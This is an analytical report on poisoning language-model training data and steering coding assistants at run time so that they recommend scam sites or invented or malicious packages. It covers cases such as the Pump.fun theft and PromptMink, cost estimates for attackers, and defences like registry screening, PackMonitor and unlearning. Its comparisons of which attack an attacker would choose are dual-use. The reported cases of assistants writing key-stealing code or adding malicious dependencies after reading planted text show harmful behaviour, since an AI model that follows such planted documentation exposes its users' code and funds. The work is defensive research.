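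The researchers started with two industry blocklists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. Three language models used the text of each page to write programming requests that the page might help with. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote code for about 265,000 requests without searching the web. Three scam-detection services checked the addresses in the code, and a program counted as malicious if any service flagged an address. On average, 4.24% of programs were malicious. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code.

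Ordinary programming requests would almost certainly produce a lower rate of malicious code. Chen and colleagues had requests written to lead a model to one specific scam page, and many of those requests contained the scam site's address. When a model copies an address from the request, its output is not evidence about its training data. Of the 3,150 requests that drew malicious code from all four models, 1,991 mentioned a scam address and 1,159, about one in 230 of all requests, did not.

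The researchers checked by hand that the requests were plausible, then made a benchmark of 1,377 of them and gave it to seven models released in 2025. The table separates the 342 requests that mention a scam address from the 1,035 that don't.

| Model | Malicious code, address in request | Malicious code, no address in request | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
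| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 42.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41.5% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

The rates are this high because the benchmark, which Chen and colleagues describe as a stress test, contains only requests that had already misled four older models. Comparing the two middle columns is more useful. Six of the seven models wrote malicious code more often when the request contained no scam address, so copying from the request can't explain the results.

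Gemini 2.5 Pro did best mainly because it refused so many requests. On the 637 requests that all seven models answered, its rate was 22.3%, not significantly different from GPT-5's 25.6%.

### Whether the models learned the addresses

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam content has contaminated training data on a large scale. Their best evidence is that the first four models, which came from three companies, all produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, nearly 60% of the average model's total. Their output would overlap in this way if the companies had scraped the same scam pages. In the Gemma 3 family, the more capable models also tended to write malicious addresses more often, which would make sense if they remembered more of their training data.

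However, the models could also have guessed many of the domains. A request can mention a scam's brand without giving its address, and scammers often use the brand as the domain. A model asked for code that connects to a service called Acme Swap could guess the domain by adding ".com" to "acmeswap", even if the domain was not in its training data. Different models would tend to make the same guess. They had fewer complete addresses in common, only 1,119, which suggests that they often made up the part after the domain. Models could also have guessed the nonexistent package names on Churilov's list, which five models share.

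The dates also don't show whether the models learned the scam sites' addresses in training or guessed them. Chen and colleagues found scam sites that were missing from their original blocklists, and the maintainers of one list confirmed 62 of them. The researchers infer that these sites had escaped detection for over a year, because the four models' training data ended by August 2024. This assumes that the models learned the addresses in training. If the models guessed the addresses, the sites could be newer.

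Registration dates would help rule out some cases, since a model can't have learned about a scam site registered after its training data ended. An earlier date would not prove that the training data mentioned the site, and nobody outside the companies that trained the models can search that data for these addresses.

Some of the scam addresses the models produced probably come from training data, because scam pages are common on the web and filters for well-written text don't check for fraud. If so, this is good evidence that harmful names can pass from the web into commercial models. It doesn't demonstrate a targeted attack, because any of thousands of scam addresses counted as a success, whereas an attacker with a package needs the model to produce one particular name.

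### A theft in November 2024

According to Chen and colleagues, one user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens from Pump.fun, a cryptocurrency trading site. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of his wallet to a fake trading service. The script contained errors, and he debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost all the cryptocurrency in the wallet, worth about $2,500.

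The scammers had published documentation for the fake service on several popular developer platforms, in wording that closely matched the user's request. Pump.fun offered no official trading interface, so there was little genuine documentation alongside the fake. A small amount of planted text should have the most influence on narrow topics like this.

The case is therefore a real example of someone publishing misleading technical text and a model recommending what it promoted. But the recommendation may not have come from training. Pump.fun opened in January 2024, and Chen and colleagues give October 2023 as GPT-4o's training cutoff. If ChatGPT was using that model, it more likely found the address through a web search or learned it in a later update. The address was not a hallucination, because the fake service existed when ChatGPT recommended it.

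### Wrong names that spread by copying

Nonexistent package names can also spread across the web without an attacker. In an experiment published in March 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the name `huggingface-cli`. Models had repeatedly suggested this name instead of `huggingface_hub`, the real package for working with the Hugging Face site. Lanyado's package received over 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*. Alibaba put the wrong installation command in the instructions for one of its public repositories, as DZone also reports.

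The downloads show that many people or programs tried to install the package, but not how many were following a model's recommendation. The real package installs a command called `huggingface-cli`, so people could easily make the same mistake without a model. One automated build system can also download a package hundreds of times. The Alibaba page is more relevant to poisoning because a trusted company published the wrong name where developers could use it and crawlers could collect it.

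The spread of `react-codeshift` is easier to trace. The name combines those of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen found it while searching public code for unpublished packages called through npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it in one step (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). He registered `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026 to keep attackers from taking it. By then, 237 GitHub repositories mentioned it.

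Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, traced all the repositories to a single commit on 17 October 2025. The commit added 47 skills written by a language model, at least two of which contained instructions for coding agents to run the nonexistent package. Most of the other repositories were direct copies. One user had copied the skills into more than 30 repositories, and someone had translated them into Japanese. None of the repositories was well known.

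Nobody has shown how the model came to write the name. In a later article, Aikido says only that "we can guess" the model invented the package while writing the skills. DZone says the name spread to 237 repositories after Eriksen registered it, but Eriksen says he found it in those repositories before he registered it.

The new package had about 74 downloads on its first day and then 12 over the next five days. Eriksen says that npm packages nobody uses typically get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. He attributes the later downloads to coding agents following the skills. That is plausible, but the download counts don't show who or what made the requests, and a few could have come from curious people or late scanners.

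### Copies as accidental poison

Skills like these can also affect later models if a developer collects them for training. A later model could learn a nonexistent package name that an earlier model invented, and its users could then publish that name in more repositories. Although no attacker would have planted the name, the training data would contain the same kind of statement that an attacker would plant.

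There is no evidence that this has happened with `react-codeshift`. The crawl behind The Stack v3 ended in August 2025, two months before the skills appeared, so they can't be in that dataset. A later crawl could include them, but removing near-duplicates would reduce hundreds of identical copies to one. The Japanese translation and other edited versions might survive separately, so a dataset would probably contain a handful of different texts, far fewer than 237. Even that few could occasionally be enough, as in the *LMEnt* experiments.

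There may now be more articles about `react-codeshift` than distinct skills that recommended it. Most of the articles say that a model invented the name, so training data that includes them contains the warning as well as the name. It is an open question whether training on these warnings would make a model more or less likely to suggest the package.

### PromptMink and documentation written for models

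Attackers have also published real packages with documentation that seems designed to attract coding agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign of 60 packages, in more than 300 versions, over seven months. Pezo's company, ReversingLabs, calls the campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

The attackers used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer offered working cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. Most of their many dependencies were popular and harmless, but a few were second-layer packages that stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers could replace it without losing the first layer's reputation. After one removal in October 2025, they published identical code under a new name the same day.

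The README files, which describe what a package does, praised the packages at length. Pezo suggests that the intended readers may have been coding agents looking for a package that matched their task. He points out that attackers can test such text on a model before publishing it, which they can't easily do with human victims.

He found two cases of agents apparently using the packages. In January 2026, a bot posted on Moltbook, a site where AI agents talk to one another, that one of the packages had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added a package from the campaign as a dependency of a cryptocurrency trading project. The co-author credit shows that the model helped with the commit, but not whether the model or the human developer chose the package.

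The campaign is better evidence of run-time steering than of poisoning through training. The first package Pezo found dates from September 2025, five months before the commit. That leaves little time for a crawler to collect the documentation and for a developer to train and release a new model on it. An agent could instead have found the package by searching the registry and reading the package's README. This explanation is more likely but unproven, because Pezo provides no record of such a search. The packages also existed when the agents used them, so the agents did not hallucinate them.

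PromptMink could still affect training. If a crawler collects the documentation, a future model may learn to recommend packages that npm has since removed. An attacker could then register those names, unless npm keeps them blocked.

### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov's data suggest that most package names invented by models stay unregistered for months. Of the 2,282 nonexistent names in his survey, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. Attackers therefore probably don't need to plant a new name just to find one that is free.

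Even this low figure doesn't measure attacks. Of the 25, Churilov could confirm malware in only one, which npm removed. Another 22 were published packages whose files he did not inspect, and the remaining two were empty. Researchers sometimes reserve invented names to protect users, and developers may choose the same names by coincidence, since many of them sound plausible. Comparing them with equally plausible names that no model had suggested would show how much of the 1.1% is coincidence.

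On 29 April 2026 Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the security company Socket a list of the names that all five models invented. The next day he accidentally published the list in his code repository and an open archive, which made the survey an unplanned test of the effect of publicity. He noticed the mistake in July but did not fully remove the list until 7 November, and someone else's public copy still contains it.

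If publishing a name attracts attackers, names on the published list should have been registered more often than similar unpublished names. Churilov compared the list with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented, matching the two groups by name length and frequency. He wrote down the plan before checking the registries, although only his own records confirm the date.

| Names | Number | Registered |
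|---|---|---|
| Main test, published | 87 | 0 |
| Main test, unpublished | 101 | 2 |
| All published | 104 | 1 |
| All unpublished | 2,178 | 24 |

Publication did not detectably increase registrations in the main test. The registration rate was 2.0 percentage points lower with publication (95% confidence interval from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher). If publication had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.50).

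This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. Churilov calculates that the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Suppose publication had doubled the overall rate from 1.1% to 2.2%. The chance of seeing no registrations among 87 names would still have been

$$(1 - 0.022)^{87} \approx 0.14$$

or about one in seven. The list also had little publicity. People downloaded the archive only 20 times, so few attackers may have known about it.

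The low registration rate suggests that a rival is unlikely to claim a planted name by chance, and an attacker could reduce that risk further by registering the name early. But it also means that thousands of names that models already suggest are unclaimed, which weakens the case for planting one.

### Suggested names that once contained malware

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had previously belonged to malicious packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced each package with a harmless placeholder before the survey. The other ten were on PyPI, which had removed the packages. All 23 are listed as malicious in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malware.

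The names may match because the attackers queried older models and registered the names those models invented. The attackers may also have imitated the names of real packages, and the models then made similar mistakes. Or the newer models may have learned the names from text about the malicious packages, such as security warnings or the attackers' own documentation. A name learned from documentation written to promote the package would be close to a planted one, especially if the author wanted models to learn it.

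Churilov did not test these explanations. The 23 names are a good place to start looking for planted names, because they have already been connected with attackers on the web. Since the models' training data is private, researchers could first search open web datasets for text that recommended the packages before the registries removed them.

### The August 2026 packages

In August 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious packages on npm in two days. Some reports linked the package names to AI. The headline of one, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026), states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations.

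The claim seems to come from OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, which counted 788 packages. Its text is less certain than its title, saying only that the names "appear to" be slopsquatting or randomly generated typosquatting, and it reports no test in which a model suggested any of them. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that combine a few recurring terms with other words, and doesn't mention model output.

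CloudSEK, a security company that eventually counted 993 packages, gives a more convincing explanation. It found that the names copied those of private packages at Tinkoff, the Russian financial group now called T-Bank, which suggests dependency confusion rather than slopsquatting. The names covered the group's instalment payment product, business banking platform and other internal software.

Other details support this. OSV's malware record *MAL-2026-12847* (2026) covers a package with "tinkoff" in its name that used some of the same download servers that OpenSourceMalware lists. Many packages had unusually high version numbers, beginning with 35. Attackers use high numbers in dependency confusion because some package managers select the newest version available. The macOS malware also contained addresses at a domain belonging to the bank.

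OpenSourceMalware suspects a connection to an earlier campaign called Moika, which used similar methods. OSV's *MAL-2026-5032* (2026) describes Moika as another dependency confusion campaign, with inflated version numbers and packages that imitated internal ones. No published evidence ties the August names to model output, and given the evidence about the bank, the attackers would have had good reason to choose them without consulting a model.

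### PhantomRaven and a near miss

The link to AI is more plausible for PhantomRaven, a campaign of 126 npm packages that Koi Security reported in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* puts their total downloads at 86,434. The packages looked almost empty, but they fetched malicious code from the attacker's server when someone installed them.

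Koi Security says that the attacker chose names that models hallucinate. Several are shortened versions of real names, for example without the prefix `eslint-plugin-`, which is usual for add-ons to ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. A model could leave out the prefix when recommending an add-on, but so could a person installing one after seeing the short name in an ESLint settings file, where the prefix is optional. Many of the other names look like those of companies' internal packages, which suggests that the attacker was also trying dependency confusion.

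Koi Security found other published packages that depended on PhantomRaven and says their developers had followed AI recommendations. Its report includes no conversations or model tests to support this. Download counts aren't evidence for it either, because they include automated downloads and don't record why anyone installed a package. Some of the names may well be hallucinations, but the campaign is still only a suspected case of slopsquatting.

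In *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, Churchill (2026) describes a single near miss, in which a coding agent recommended a malicious package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The engineer looked at the source code, saw that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. Churchill says that the model had invented the name and an attacker had already registered it. A package that new is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data, but if the agent could search the web, it might have found the package there instead of inventing the name.

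### No confirmed planted package

No public report confirms that anyone has made a commercial model recommend a nonexistent package by planting its name in training data. Confirming this would require evidence that someone placed the text for that purpose, that the text reached the training set, and that the model later produced the name without reading it in a search or a file. None of the cases here meets all three conditions. The Pump.fun theft comes closest to meeting the first, since scammers published documentation for a service they controlled. However, it concerned an existing web address rather than a nonexistent package, and may not have involved training.

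The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators usually discover a malicious package by what its code does, and the code does not show how a model learned the package's name. Koi Security and OpenSourceMalware both described campaigns as slopsquatting without reporting that they had asked any model for package recommendations. Even if a model had recommended the packages, that would not have shown that someone planted their names in its training data.

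## Estimates of what an attack would cost

One possible reason nobody has confirmed a planted package name is that planting one costs more than it is worth. Researchers have estimated how many web pages an attacker would have to try, but other factors, such as the wait for a new model, are harder to estimate.

### How many pages an attacker would have to try

Suppose an attacker wants $n$ poisoned documents in a training set, and each attempt to plant one succeeds with probability $p$. On average, the number of pages the attacker must try is

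$$\frac{n}{p}$$

Graf and colleagues apply this formula to website comments. With their inclusion probability of 0.13% and the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish, it gives

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

An attacker would post about 6,500 comments to get 250 into the training set. Most attempts would end immediately, because only 3.4% of pages have comments. The researchers estimate that the attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages in total, which allows for a lower probability of inclusion. They consider this feasible with automated commenting but don't estimate the price in money.

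But training a model to produce gibberish is much easier than training it to recommend a package name. In Graf and colleagues' own experiments, the lowest poison rate that shifted a brand preference meant using about 10,000 short passages. They don't convert this into pages, but the same division gives about 8 million pages and 260,000 posted comments.

The total changes with the training result used. *Believe It or Not* (2025) taught finished models false facts by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The models typically began to accept a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and far-fetched facts needed more. The table applies the formula to each result with a probability of 0.13%. The resulting page totals are not the researchers' estimates.

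| Experiment | What the models learned | Documents | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger, with no post-training | 250 | 190,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate | A fixed command after a rare string, for 1.4% of prompts | 2,500 | 2 million |
| *Believe It or Not* | A false fact, through fine-tuning | 2,000–10,000 | 1.5–8 million |
| Graf and colleagues, lowest rate | A brand preference, 2.3 points above normal after fine-tuning | 10,000 | 8 million |
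| Hu and colleagues, highest rate | A fixed command, for 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts depending on the trigger | 500,000 | 400 million |

The largest total is about 2,000 times the smallest, while counting only pages that accept comments without an account would raise each total about fourfold. The cost therefore depends mainly on which training result applies to package names, and none of these experiments planted a package name.

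There is little reason to choose the first row. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the 250-document result but warns that it doesn't prove the same number could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. That paper is about data theft, but the warning applies equally to package names. Even for simple behaviours, the number may not be constant. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, sensitivity to gibberish and language-switching poison changed with model size and during training.

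Document lengths also differ between rows. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the first row's target rises to about 8,400 short comments, or 6.5 million pages, close to the total for a brand preference.

### Popular topics cost more

For an ordinary programming question, planted text has to compete with clean text about the same task. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested a similar competition by continuing to pretrain models on data that contradicted facts they had already learned. When a tenth of the data was poisoned, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. When half was poisoned, the figure rose to 27 to 33%, still below the false answer's share of the data.

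If a package name behaves in the same way, the number of passages an attacker needs depends on the topic. Let $c$ be the number of clean passages about a task and $s$ the share that the planted text must reach. Then

$$n = \frac{s}{1-s} \times c$$

With a target share of 10%, a task with 1,000 clean passages needs about 110 planted ones, so an attacker would have to try about 85,000 pages. A task with a million clean passages needs about 110,000 planted ones, or 85 million pages. Popular tasks probably have more clean text and more potential victims, so the tasks that take the fewest pages to poison would tend to be those that the fewest people ask about.

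This calculation could overestimate what the attacker needs, because the claim that `no such parser` reads dates is plausible and contradicts nothing the model has learned. *Believe It or Not* found that plausible facts needed less variety in the training text than far-fetched ones.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that one inclusion probability applies to every attempt. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, trying about 10% more pages would give an attacker a 95% chance of getting at least 250 documents into the training set. But a model developer who strips all comments from web pages would exclude every planted comment, however many pages the attacker tried. An outsider can't know in advance which developers do this.

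Website owners can also lower the probability that a comment is crawled by moderating comments or requiring accounts. One platform runs the comments on 85.2% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found them, so a change to its default settings could affect most of the attacker's targets. If owners deleted nine in ten of the attacker's comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to try ten times as many pages to get the same number crawled.

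Months can pass between the crawl and the release of a model trained on it, and the attacker earns nothing from the model in that time. There is a small risk that a rival will register the package name first, but few invented names are registered within six months.

Exposure is a bigger risk. An attacker can vary the wording of the comments but not the package name, because the model must learn it exactly. Anyone who notices one suspicious comment can search for the name and find many of the others. A campaign of 260,000 comments would be much easier to notice than one of 6,500. Once someone reports the package, the registry can remove it and block the name. The attacker then loses the whole investment and has to start again with a new name, whereas someone who registers names that models already invent can move on to another.

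The attacker also can't rely on adding more poisoned text to make up for what post-training removes, since doing so barely helped in Graf and colleagues' largest model. Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training that gives high-quality data more weight. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how well poison survives this phase. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened their German backdoor.

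### Prices for other kinds of poisoning

Some published work estimates the cost of poisoning, but not the cost of planting text in web comments. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls web-scale poisoning practical and cites a $60 attack on an image dataset, but that attack depended on expired domains and can't be used to plant text.

Two other papers deal with later stages of training. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) estimates that choosing the most effective examples for poisoning a fine-tuning dataset takes about 76 hours of GPU time for one small benchmark. This figure excludes the work of getting the examples into someone's dataset. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who changes people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It measures the attacker's effort by how far those judgements must shift, which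 has no equivalent for someone posting on websites.

### Registering invented names

The simplest alternative is to register names that models already invent. Churilov estimates that collecting 199,840 answers from five models cost $1,160.29 at list prices. The survey found 2,282 nonexistent names, so each cost about 50 cents to find, and registration is free. Churilov personally paid for most of the survey, so one person can afford a search on this scale.

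A smaller search would cost even less. Anthropic's two models accounted for $629 of the total, while DeepSeek V3.2 answered the same number of prompts as each of the other models for $11.11. Collecting the generations took about a week. These figures exclude the work of writing the software and the malicious package, but all of these methods would require a malicious package.

PyPI's security team judged that outsiders could register only 41 of the names on Churilov's original list of names shared by all five models, and Socket found 12 more on npm. An attacker could still have registered dozens of names that several models recommend to users, without poisoning any training data.

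The main weakness of this approach is that each name reaches few people. The 104 names on the corrected list came up 2,699 times in total, or about 26 times each, which is one answer in 7,700 for an average name. The survey covers thousands of tasks, so a name may come up much more often for some of them, but the attacker has to accept whatever topics the models make mistakes on.

### Steering models at run time

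Run-time steering also lets the attacker choose the package name, and it works as soon as an assistant reads the planted document. It can take very little text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each target question. But those documents were already in the collection the model searched. Getting them into a company's private documentation may be the hardest part, and the attacker has to repeat it for each company.

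Assistants that search the web can all find the same public page. The cost of reaching each victim may also fall. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models make it practical to tailor attacks to individual users, which once took too much human effort. They add that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

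The table compares the three approaches.

| | Registering invented names | Run-time steering | Poisoning training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Tens to thousands of dollars in model queries | A few documents for each question, plus access to what the assistant reads | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of attempted pages |
| Delay | Days | None once the assistant reads the text | Months or more |
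| Choice of name | Only names that models invent | Any available name | Any available name that the model learns exactly |
| Choice of topic | Only topics on which models invent names | Any topic the documents cover | Any topic, but popular ones probably cost more |
| Possible victims | Users of every model that invents the name | Users whose assistants read the text | Users of every model that learns the name |

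### What poisoning would offer in return

Poisoning could let an attacker choose a package name that sounds trustworthy and a topic that matters to a particular group, such as programmers who handle cryptocurrency, without access to what each victim's assistant reads. If several model developers train on the same web archive, one set of comments could reach several models. Common Crawl supplies all of the data in DCLM and FineWeb, two well-known open datasets. The comments might survive one company's filters and training but not another's.

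A planted name would also be harder to remove than a malicious document. But the registry could still stop people from installing the package, so the model's continued recommendations would be of little use to the attacker.

Planted comments might also work before any model trains on them, because an assistant that searches the web could find them and recommend the package. The attacker would then reach some victims sooner, but people would also have more chances to discover the campaign.

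### Cheap to attempt, but rarely the best choice

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report also uses this result to challenge the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk. The argument is strongest for an attacker who already controls many automated accounts and could post a few thousand more comments at very little cost.

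A low cost per comment doesn't make poisoning a sensible choice. An attacker who only wants people to install malware can immediately register, for free, package names that models already invent, and one who wants a particular victim can try to steer that person's assistant. Either attacker would soon know whether the method worked, whereas someone poisoning training data may wait months and then find that the model never learned the name.

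For most criminals, then, poisoning is probably the worst of the three options. It makes more sense for a patient, well-funded group that wants a specific kind of victim and can't reach their documents. It would also become more attractive if models stopped inventing package names or registries blocked the invented names. Churilov's survey shows little sign so far that models are stopping.

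## Screening training data and generated code for nonexistent packages

A planted package name is easier to check than most poisoned text, because anyone can search PyPI and see that the package doesn't exist. There is no similar index for checking a claim such as "Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus". Model developers can look up the package names in their training data before they use it, and the names in the model's answers afterwards. They need to look up each name only once, however many pages contain it.

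This advantage lasts only until the attacker registers the name. Even before then, lookups raise many false alarms.

### How a screen would work

Churilov built a screen for the answers of five models, and most of it would also work on training data. It has five steps.

1. Software extracts package names from installation commands and import statements. Churilov took only the first package after each `pip install` and skipped files that list a project's dependencies, as well as other installers such as Poetry and Yarn. A screen for training data should include them, since repositories often declare their dependencies there.
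2. It discards strings that can't be packages. These include file paths, leftovers from code templates, names that break the registry's rules, and modules from the language's standard library, which need no installation. (`no such parser` would drop out here because of its spaces.)
3. It converts import names to package names. Churilov used a public list of about 1,157 common imports. If a name appeared only in import statements and the list linked it to a real package, he treated the code as correct. If the name also appeared in an installation command, he kept it as a candidate, because the command fetches whatever is registered under that exact name.
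4. It looks up the remaining names. Churilov queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four results agreed.
5. It compares dates, to find out whether the package existed when the text appeared.

Churilov limited his queries to one per second for each server. At that rate, checking a million names would take more than 11 days, so a developer with a large training set would do better to download the registry's full list of names.

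The last step matters because registries change. Suppose a crawler collects a page in March that recommends a package, and someone registers the package in May. A lookup in June finds it, but a copy of the registry's list from March does not. Without such a copy, a developer can compare the date of the package's first upload with the date of the page, and flag the name if

$$t_{\text{first upload}} > t_{\text{page collected}}$$

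Churilov applied the same rule, using the time when a model generated each name. Otherwise, a live lookup in November would have counted 25 of the names as real because someone had registered them after a model generated them. For the 24 of these that he had never published, the median delay before registration was 89 days, and the shortest was 13.

It is unclear whether any model developer screens its training data for nonexistent packages. Hugging Face's documented steps for The Stack v3 don't include such a screen. Graf and colleagues say that current pipelines mostly filter whole documents and don't separate a page's main text from what visitors add, but that commercial developers may filter differently. Eriksen's search for unpublished npx packages was a narrow version of this screen, and his discovery of `react-codeshift` shows that it can find a nonexistent name that has spread by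 copying.

### False alarms

Churilov's corrections to his survey show how often a simple screen is wrong. He rechecked all the names that earlier versions had flagged, 2,299 for PyPI and 1,146 for npm.

| Result of the recheck | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction noise, such as file paths | 313 | 383 |
| Name that the registry would reject | 81 | 150 |
| Import name of a real package | 54 | – |
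| Package that already existed | 84 | 77 |
| Undetermined | 21 | 0 |
| Nonexistent when the model generated it | 1,746 | 536 |
| Total flagged at first | 2,299 | 1,146 |

About a quarter of the PyPI names and more than half of the npm names were false alarms or remained undetermined. The packages that already existed were wrongly flagged as nonexistent mostly because the earlier versions used lists from 2025, which were out of date by the time the models ran.

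Import names make up only 2% of the PyPI candidates in the table, but they belong to packages that models mention often, and they were the largest correction to every model's count. Of the 296 mentions that Churilov removed for Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 were correct imports. A training-data filter that mistook import names for nonexistent packages could delete large amounts of correct code about popular packages.

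Standard-library modules caused no false alarms among Churilov's candidates, but *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reports that they can inflate the measured hallucination rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. The difference probably comes from how the two studies collected names. The second study asked small models for lists of useful packages, which may well include modules such as `json` or `math`.

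Private packages and projects' own files would also cause false alarms in training data. Companies sometimes publish code that imports packages from their internal registries, which no public list covers. Many projects also import their own files, and these imports look just like package imports. Software can recognise such files only with the whole repository, not from a tutorial snippet. An installation command for an internal package may still deserve a flag, because an outsider who runs it could fall victim to dependency confusion.

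Old pages may also recommend packages that existed at the time but have since disappeared. The models in Churilov's survey suggested 15 npm names whose packages are no longer published, and 14 of those had disappeared before the survey began. A registry snapshot from the time of the page would show whether the package existed then. Current records often can't show this, because PyPI gives no creation date for a malicious package it has removed.

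A developer could reduce the work by sorting flagged names by how many separate websites recommend them. Planted names would rise towards the top, along with mistakes that many people make independently, while a misspelling on one page would fall to the bottom. The developer could remove advice to install planted names and common mistakes without finding out who wrote it, since the model shouldn't learn to recommend either. Articles that warn about nonexistent packages would need an exception.

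### Filters for text from strangers

Graf and colleagues propose three other filters, which look at where text came from and not at package names.

A developer could filter comments separately from the rest of a page, by removing them all or applying stricter rules for their quality or age. Removing them all would also discard useful comments, including those that point out a wrong package name in a tutorial.

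Another filter, based on provenance, would give less weight to pages where people can post without an account. This would affect many harmless pages, because the filter would apply to every such page regardless of what was posted there.

The last check would compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages where visitors had added text between crawls. It needs at least two copies and would miss a comment already in the first. New comments are also normal on a busy site, so a flag would be weak evidence on its own. It would be more useful combined with a lookup, for example if the same unregistered package name appeared in new comments on dozens of sites.

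Graf and colleagues report no tests of these suggestions. The suggestions would do little about text that an attacker publishes on a personal website or in a code repository, which have no comment section to examine. A package lookup, by contrast, works wherever the name appears.

### Allowing only listed packages

Developers can also screen package names while a model is writing its answer. *PackMonitor* prevents a model from completing an installation command with a package that isn't on a given list.

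A model writes one token at a time, after giving every possible next token a score. PackMonitor follows the output and does nothing until the model starts a `pip install` command in a block of code. From then on, it checks each possible token against a list of 706,618 PyPI names. If $x$ is the part of the name written so far and $\ell(v)$ is the score of token $v$, the new score is

$$\ell'(v) = \begin{cases} \ell(v) & \text{if some listed name begins with } x + v \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

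The model can't choose a token whose score is minus infinity. The model can end a package name only when the name so far matches a complete entry on the list.

In tests on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, 3.25 to 8.39% of the packages the models recommended without PackMonitor didn't exist. With PackMonitor, none of the recommended packages were nonexistent, and answers took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Converting the package list into a form that the software can search quickly takes 4.4 seconds and would otherwise cause most of the delay, so PackMonitor does it once and then loads a saved copy in under a tenth of a second.

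The 0% result follows from the design, because the same list restricted the models and determined which packages counted as real. The guarantee covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not import statements, files that list dependencies, or coding agents, though the researchers say the method could be adapted to other installers.

A package on the list can also be wrong for the task. If a model starts writing a planted name and PackMonitor blocks the rest, the model has to finish with a real name that starts the same way. The tests didn't measure whether the resulting packages suited the task. Scores on the HumanEval programming problems stayed exactly the same, but those problems rarely call for an installation command, so PackMonitor would seldom have restricted the output.

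Only someone who controls how the model generates text can use this method. A company that runs an open model can do so, but a customer of a commercial assistant usually can't and would have to check the finished answer instead.

### Training the names out of a model

A second approach changes the model so that it stops suggesting nonexistent packages. The 2024 package survey tested ordinary fine-tuning on answers without hallucinated names. According to *PackMonitor*, this cut one DeepSeek model's hallucination rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its HumanEval score fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

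Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a more selective method called adaptive unlearning. The model answers programming requests, and software checks the packages it names against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently. It makes existing package names more likely and nonexistent ones less likely, and keeps all other text close to what the model would have written before. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is a weighted sum:

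$$\mathcal{L} = 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{existing}} + 1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nonexistent}} + 1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other text}}$$

The last term was essential. In an early version without it, the model's coding ability fell sharply and it sometimes didn't stop generating text.

When a request no longer produces nonexistent packages, the model rewords it and the process continues, so the method can find names that nobody listed in advance. The method reduced the hallucination rate from 21.23% to 2.56% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

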